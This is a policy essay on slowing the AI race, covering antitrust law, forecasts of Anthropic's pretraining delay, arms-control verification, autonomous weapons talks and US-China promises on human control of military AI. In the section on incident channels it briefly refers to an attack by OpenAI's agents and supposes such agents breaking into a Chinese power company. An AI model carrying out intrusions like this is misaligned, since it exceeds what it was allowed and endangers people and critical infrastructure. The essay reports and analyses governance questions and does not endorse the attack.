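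But if companies are right that none of them can safely slow down alone, and the law allows no exemption for slowing down together, only the government can solve the problem. An administration that prefers self-regulation and rejects coordination among the companies rules out both ways of slowing the race. The accord leaves room for some cooperation, because the companies can discuss how to test and control their models without agreeing when to build them.

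The government could permit more than this without a general exemption. Each of the existing routes is narrow.

| Legal route | What it offers | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A letter from the Justice Department | The department says in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan | It does not bind private plaintiffs or state governments |
| The National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research gets a balanced assessment, and plaintiffs who win get only their actual losses if the partners have notified the government | It is meant for research that companies do together, and generally excludes agreements not to do other research |
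| The Defense Production Act | Companies in a government-sponsored agreement for national defence gain a defence against antitrust claims | The attorney general must find that no less restrictive agreement would do |
| A law that sets the pace | Companies obey a public rule instead of agreeing with each other | Congress has to pass it |

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act to sponsor an agreement, similar in form, that let manufacturers and distributors coordinate supplies of medical equipment. AI companies could use the same procedure to agree on a temporary delay, provided the administration decided that national defence required it. Officials would have to attend the meetings and could withdraw their approval. An administration that considers the companies' request "moat-digging" is unlikely to decide that national defence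 requires a delay.

A law is the cleanest solution. Companies may lobby for it together, because antitrust law generally protects joint appeals to the government. Under such a law, they would not need to promise each other anything, and it could cover a holdout that would never have signed a pledge. It could also give smaller companies and customers a say in the terms. But Congress may take years to pass it, while companies that expect AI research to accelerate within months want to coordinate now.

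### How much time has Anthropic's delay bought?

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 until at least January, to allow time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage of the November essay in which Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in so close a race and says that no security incident prompted the delay.

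In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks this slightly underestimates the effect.

The main reason is that Anthropic stopped one training run while its other research continued. Its staff can still improve their algorithms, refine existing models and run smaller experiments, perhaps with some of the chips that the large run would have used. They can then apply what they have learned when pretraining starts. As a rough illustration, if the new model would have made research 6 percent faster, getting it six weeks later loses about 6 percent of 42 days, or two and a half days of progress. The forecasters' model is much more detailed, but there too a delay of weeks can shrink to days because other research partly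 substitutes for the delayed run.

Waiting periods do better in the same forecasts because they slow the use of AI to build more AI and apply again with each new model.

| Measure | Median delay until AI can do all AI research | Median delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

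These figures are very uncertain, and they overstate the policies' effect. To have the estimated effect, the longer waiting period would have to apply to every small improvement in a model, but Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The 14-day estimate also assumes that the wait continues throughout the acceleration, but Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment.

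Both Amodei and the forecasters can be right about the six weeks. If Anthropic leads by three months, a six-week delay gives up about half of its lead, which is a large commercial sacrifice. But the delay does little to postpone danger, because rivals keep working and Anthropic's own research continues. Even a leader that stopped all work could hold back the frontier only until the next company caught up. If it were three weeks ahead and stopped for six, it would postpone the next advance by about three weeks.

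The number of days also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. If it uses the six weeks to stop a rival from stealing its weights, the delay could be worth far more than 2 to 3 days. Outsiders cannot yet tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false claim made so publicly would probably provoke a whistleblower. Embedded evaluators could settle the question by comparing Anthropic's training plans from before the announcement with its records of computer use afterwards.

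A third reader defended Anthropic's refusal to stop for longer on its own. Suppose AI development has an 80 percent chance of going well if a careful company leads and a 60 percent chance if a careless one does. A careful company that stops alone then makes the world less safe, because it lets a careless one take the lead. The argument depends on the company believing it is the careful one, and every company in the race can believe that about itself. If they could all stop together and raise the chance to 90 percent, they should all prefer that, whichever of them is actually careful.

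Lifland and colleagues doubt that a slowdown within the United States would last long enough, because they think making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. They would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, they would resume research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

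## Governments and armed forces

An international slowdown would need the consent of governments whose armed forces depend on the same chips and models as AI companies do. The United States and China have made several promises about military AI since 2024, and delegates from more than a hundred states have debated weapons that choose their own targets at talks in Geneva. Neither the promises nor the talks have yet produced a limit that a rival could verify.

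### Why software is harder to limit than missiles

Cold War nuclear treaties limited large objects. A missile silo takes months to dig, and satellites can photograph it. A missile's range depends on its engines and fuel, so a state that wants a longer range has to build a new version and test it in flights that rivals can track. An inspector who counted the missiles at a base on Monday could be fairly confident of the number on Friday.

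Software is the decisive part of a weapon that uses AI. A drone that waits for a pilot's command and a drone that attacks by itself can have the same body, camera and chip. An army could turn one into the other by updating the whole fleet's software, perhaps an hour after inspectors left. Developers can also test much of the software in simulation, which satellites can't detect.

Civilian and military versions look alike too. A program that helps a farmer's drone recognise weeds works much like one that helps an attack drone recognise tanks. Universities and companies publish much of the research behind both.

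### How much an inspector may see

Arming is as wasteful as the spending in Tullock's contest, so two rivals should usually be able to find a bargain that suits both. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is monitoring. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's arming to prove compliance, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Sometimes no level of monitoring does both, and the rivals keep arming even though both would prefer to stop.

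Their evidence comes from Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. By their count, these arms races account for almost 40 percent of global arming over two centuries.

Iraq is the clearest of the three. It secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but kept obstructing the United Nations inspectors sent to confirm that they were gone. President Saddam Hussein had some reason to fear the inspectors. American intelligence officers used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on the forces that protected him, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of those forces' buildings. To prove that it had no banned weapons, Iraq would have had to reveal to its enemies how it protected Saddam.

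The contest with a spending cap of 4 can illustrate the trade-off. Each side nets 46 under the cap and 25 in the full race, a cheat gains 18 at first, and both sides give the next period a weight of 0.9. Suppose that every military site open to inspectors adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of catching a cheat in each period. It also helps the rival plan an attack, which costs the host the equivalent of 1 per period. With k sites open, the agreement is worth only 21 − k more than the race, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises to

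2/(21 − k).

| Sites open | Chance of catching a cheat | Chance needed if each site costs 1 | Chance needed if each site costs 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5% | 11% | 12% |
| 7 | 17.5% | 14% | 19% |
| 10 | 25% | 18% | 33% |
| 17 | 42.5% | 50% | None is enough |

If opening each site causes the host a loss of 1, the agreement works with 5 to 16 sites open. Inspectors see too little with fewer sites, and with more, the host gives away so much that the agreement is barely worth keeping. If the loss per site is 1.5, no number of sites works, so a modest increase in what inspectors might give away can rule out every possible agreement.

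Satellites eased this problem for the superpowers by letting each side count the other's silos without entering its bases. Neither side could have stopped the photography. Both also had missiles on submarines, which would survive an attack even if the enemy knew where every silo was. Military AI has no equivalent so far. Satellites can find a large data centre but not a targeting program.

### Dual-use technology

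Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, extend the argument in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why states manage to limit some technologies and not others. Vaynman and Volpe point to how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is integrated into armed forces and the civilian economy.

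Inspectors can monitor a technology from a distance if its military use is easy to recognise. Otherwise they have to look closely, and how much else they see depends on how widely the technology is integrated. A uranium enrichment plant can serve a power station or a bomb, but it does little besides enrich uranium, so close inspection exposes few other secrets. Agreement is least likely when a technology is widely integrated and its military use is hard to recognise. Much of AI fits that description, though the difficulty varies with the system.

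An army could let inspectors handle an autonomous drone without much risk, but the inspectors would need its code to know whether the drone can attack without a pilot. An enemy might also learn from the code how to fool the drone's camera or jam its navigation. Limits on weight, range or explosive load would be easier to check, since they concern hardware, but a drone that met them could still choose its own targets.

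In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that an army keep a sealed record of every attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. A cryptographic commitment would expose any later change to the record. If another country questioned an attack, investigators would open only the record of that attack, so the army would reveal few secrets. The scheme would fail if the army left an attack out of its records, and it could prove only that somebody had pressed a button.

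That last weakness matters more for a targeting system, which searches intelligence data and recommends whom or what to attack. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds approving each target marked by a program called Lavender. The Israeli military disputed the account and said analysts had to check each target independently. An inspector could settle such a dispute only by seeing the data, the recommendations and the officers' reasons for accepting them. Together these would reveal what the army knew about its enemies and how it had found out, so an army would be less willing to open this system to inspection than either of the other two considered here.

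An army may use the same frontier model weights as millions of office workers, so an inspector could not tell from the model whether officers use it to summarise reports or to plan a cyberattack. An inspector could tell from the army's usage logs, but no army will hand those to a rival. Two rival governments could instead limit the models before their armies receive them. Training takes place mostly in commercial data centres, where inspectors would see trade secrets but few military ones, and a limit on training would also limit the best model available to either army. It would not cover what the armed forces did with the model afterwards, including further training on secret data in their own buildings.

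### A ban without inspectors

Governments that can't agree on inspections sometimes sign a ban anyway. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids states to develop, make or keep biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, so whether it is breaking the rules depends largely on its purpose. The convention has no inspectors, but a state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

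The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because its military thought them unreliable. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme. It set up a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which produced medicines and vaccines while its scientists turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider programme.

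In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

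The lack of inspectors also made it hard for states that complied to prove it. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States, like the Soviet Union, had a secret programme. Despite years of American compliance, he changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991.

The ban still did some good. It forced the Soviet Union to hide the weapons, so Soviet leaders could not openly threaten anyone with them. It also gave the American and British governments legal grounds to press Moscow once they had Pasechnik's evidence. Most other states have kept to the ban, though many of them probably never wanted such weapons.

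An attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft after six years of negotiation. American officials argued that inspectors would be unlikely to catch cheats but might expose biodefence and drug-industry secrets. This is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, and Vaynman and Volpe would expect arms control to be difficult for this technology.

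A similar ban on autonomous weapons would probably restrain the states that wanted them least. It might restrain other states less than the biological weapons ban did, because generals doubted that germs would be useful in battle but do not doubt that drones are.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The American and Chinese leaders made their first promise on military AI in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for care in developing military AI.

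Neither government can check whether the other is keeping this promise without examining its nuclear command system, perhaps the last thing either would show a rival. Outsiders might know very little about such a system. In the 1980s, for example, Soviet engineers designed one called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if a nuclear attack had killed the country's leaders, with officers in a bunker making the final decision. The public learned how it worked only after the Cold War, from people who had been involved.

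The promise may hold without verification, since few leaders would want a program to start a nuclear war for them. In the contest model, keeping it is each side's best choice whatever the rival does, so the promise changes little. Each side can still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide may have no time to question the recommendation.

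### The talks on autonomous weapons

Armies already use autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, according to *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Governments have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention takes decisions by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision.

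For most of that time the members did not even agree to write a treaty. In 2023 they instructed their expert group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The group's draft proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", as ThePrint reports. Each army can decide for itself what suits the context, which is why the phrase could win wide support and why an investigator would find it hard to prove a violation.

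The members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary rules. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the laws of war already covered autonomous weapons.

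*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. Løvold favours a treaty and blames both countries. On Friday afternoon the text still called for negotiations on a protocol. By two in the morning it called for members to "negotiate" an "instrument" containing "prohibitions and restrictions", and left its legal force to be settled later. Russia reportedly objected to this wording. By half past three the members had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted the prohibitions and restrictions.

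The expert group has until the end of 2028 to write an instrument, and only then will members decide whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The members have made progress by moving from discussing elements of a text to writing one, but the United States and Russia can each still veto the result.

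The 98 states could write a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. Well over a hundred states joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 several European members that border Russia began to withdraw because they feared a Russian attack. Their obligations did not depend on what Russia did, and the treaty, unlike the London Naval Treaty, did not let them loosen the limits in response to a threat, so they had to leave altogether. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could lose members in the same way.

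### The 2026 summits

Outside Geneva, the United States and China have dealt with each other directly. When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) welcomed this as a more pragmatic approach but noted that technological competition was intensifying. Negotiators from both countries also discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

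Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text of the outcomes. Under the seventh item, on AI, the two sides agreed to establish a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". According to a separate paragraph, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

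The American text agrees with the Chinese one on the main points but uses different terms. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*). The Chinese text uses only "AI". The difference may be only stylistic, but an agreement on superintelligence could cover far less than one on AI, and negotiators would have to settle which they meant before they could limit anything.

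Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported no major breakthrough at the summit. Analysts still valued the working-level contacts, which could keep a dispute from escalating.

An incident channel could help in a case like the attack by OpenAI's agents that alarmed Amodei. If such agents broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an American military operation. American officials could call quickly to explain what had happened, which would help if the Chinese believed them. The Chinese text does not define an incident, set a time limit for reporting one or name the offices that would answer.

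Earlier hotlines between the United States and China have failed in crises. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, who declined. A memorandum could commit both militaries to answer calls during a crisis, but it could not force them to.

### What happened in November

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out Washington's aims for the dialogue. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". This exchange is narrower than arms control, since each country could improve its tests without slowing its AI development. But inspectors would need agreed tests to enforce any limit on capabilities, so the exchange could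 prepare for such a limit.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes two versions of the promise. The first requires human involvement in "any military decisions", while the second requires it before a "major military operation" starts. Under the second version, a general could approve an offensive and then let software choose every target.

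The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi calling for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. Xi may have agreed to one in private and chosen not to publish it, but American officials would find it hard to hold China to the agreement until Beijing confirms it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

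Neither Xinhua nor Reuters reported in those stories that the AI dialogue had held its November session. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for relations in general and expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The table shows how far outsiders could check each of these promises.

| Promise | What outsiders could check | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | Almost nothing | How much the decision depends on AI advice |
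| Humans control autonomous weapons | Sealed records of disputed attacks, if armies kept them | Whether the operator exercised any judgement |
| Humans take part in major military operations | Whether a commander signed the order | Who or what chose the targets |
| Each side reports AI incidents | Whether the other answers test calls, and incidents that the victim notices | Incidents that a government conceals |
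| The two sides discuss AI risks | Whether the meetings take place | Whether either side acts on them |
| The militaries communicate in a crisis | Whether they sign the memorandum and answer calls | Whether what they say is true |

The promises that are easiest to check restrict governments the least. Both sides can see whether a meeting or phone call took place, but meetings and calls don't reduce either side's capabilities.

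### The conditions each side sets

Several people whose consent an AI pause would need have named preconditions for one. Amodei held in December 2026 that any pause must come with verification and include China. Vice President JD Vance had raised the same worry about China in a May 2025 interview, when Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* asked him whether the US government could pause AI if it became too dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

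Vance objected to the United States pausing alone, so a verified agreement with China would answer his objection. Trump's objection goes further. After the September summit, he was reluctant to add guardrails because the United States might lose its lead. In Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He has also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, as *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports. Because he sees little danger in rapid AI development, better verification gives him no reason to slow it.

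Xi sounds more willing to accept limits. In September and November, he said that AI must stay under human control. But neither Chinese text contains an offer to limit training or admit inspectors, and a country that is behind gives up little by calling for caution. An offer to let American inspectors into one large Chinese data centre would be stronger evidence that he was willing.

Many Chinese scholars suspect that Americans who call for restraint really want to hold China back, and American policy gives them grounds. At the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions. In November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules, extending them to computers that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi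 signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved.

The two sides are close to repeating the argument over the Baruch Plan. Washington would keep its chip controls while it waited for evidence of Chinese restraint, and Beijing could reasonably want the controls relaxed before it admitted inspectors. Washington may also have less to trade than it thinks, because Beijing will give up less for American chips the less it wants them. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they are allowed to buy, because China was trying to develop its own, although he thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind.

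Britain has proposed starting with principles that many countries could accept. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In 2027 Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. Burnham wants to use the presidency to negotiate a Manchester Compact that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

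Disclosure and independent checks would give the compact more substance than another statement about human control would. If the compact required governments to report serious incidents to all members, for instance, a country harmed by American or Chinese AI would not have to rely on a private channel between the United States and China. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot punish anyone, and Trump has already rejected global rules. A text that all the members would sign in 2027 may well be as vague as the one from Geneva.

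### Whether a lead is safer than a bargain

Some American officials think the safest course is to stay ahead. Bessent called American companies' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. Unlike an agreement, a lead does not depend on Chinese honesty or on inspection methods that engineers have yet to finish, and a country that is ahead can slow down for a while if something goes wrong.

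A simple calculation shows what the choice turns on. Suppose the leader has a 75 percent chance of winning a race. A bargain preserves those odds if it holds, but if the rival cheats successfully, the leader's chance falls to 25 percent. The leader values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and the rival's safe victory at v. Its average payoff if nothing goes wrong is then A = 0.75 + 0.25v with the lead and B = 0.25 + 0.75v without it. If AI turns out safe with probability r in a race and b under a bargain, and the bargain holds with probability h, the leader should prefer the bargain when

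h × b × A + (1 − h) × r × B ≥ r × A.

The table gives the lowest value of h for which this is true.

| Chance that AI is safe in a race | Chance that AI is safe under a bargain | Needed if the rival's victory is worth 0 | Needed if the rival's victory is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 80% | 95% | 78% | 60% |
| 50% | 80% | 53% | 32% |

The more dangerous someone thinks the race is, the greater the risk of a failed agreement they can accept. Someone who thinks the race is nearly safe will want a nearly perfect agreement, while someone who sees a 50% chance of disaster can accept one that might well fail. People who disagree about verification may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous AI is. The calculation also understates the value of an agreement, because it assumes that the leader never catches a cheat in time to recover some of its lead.

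The argument for keeping a lead is weak because the American lead is short and the United States can use it for safety only by giving some of it up. A government that treats every month of its lead as essential to national security will never do that. Beijing can use the same argument to justify racing harder, and a Chinese government that expected to lose might turn to sabotage.

The nuclear record gives little support to the argument that a country can pursue both a lead and a bargain, using its lead to demand better terms. Anthropic made a similar argument in May. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when only the United States had the atomic bomb, a far greater advantage than the American lead in AI. The two countries first capped their long-range missiles after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers. Japan did accept an inferior naval ratio in 1922, but it left the treaty system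 as soon as it thought it could do better alone.
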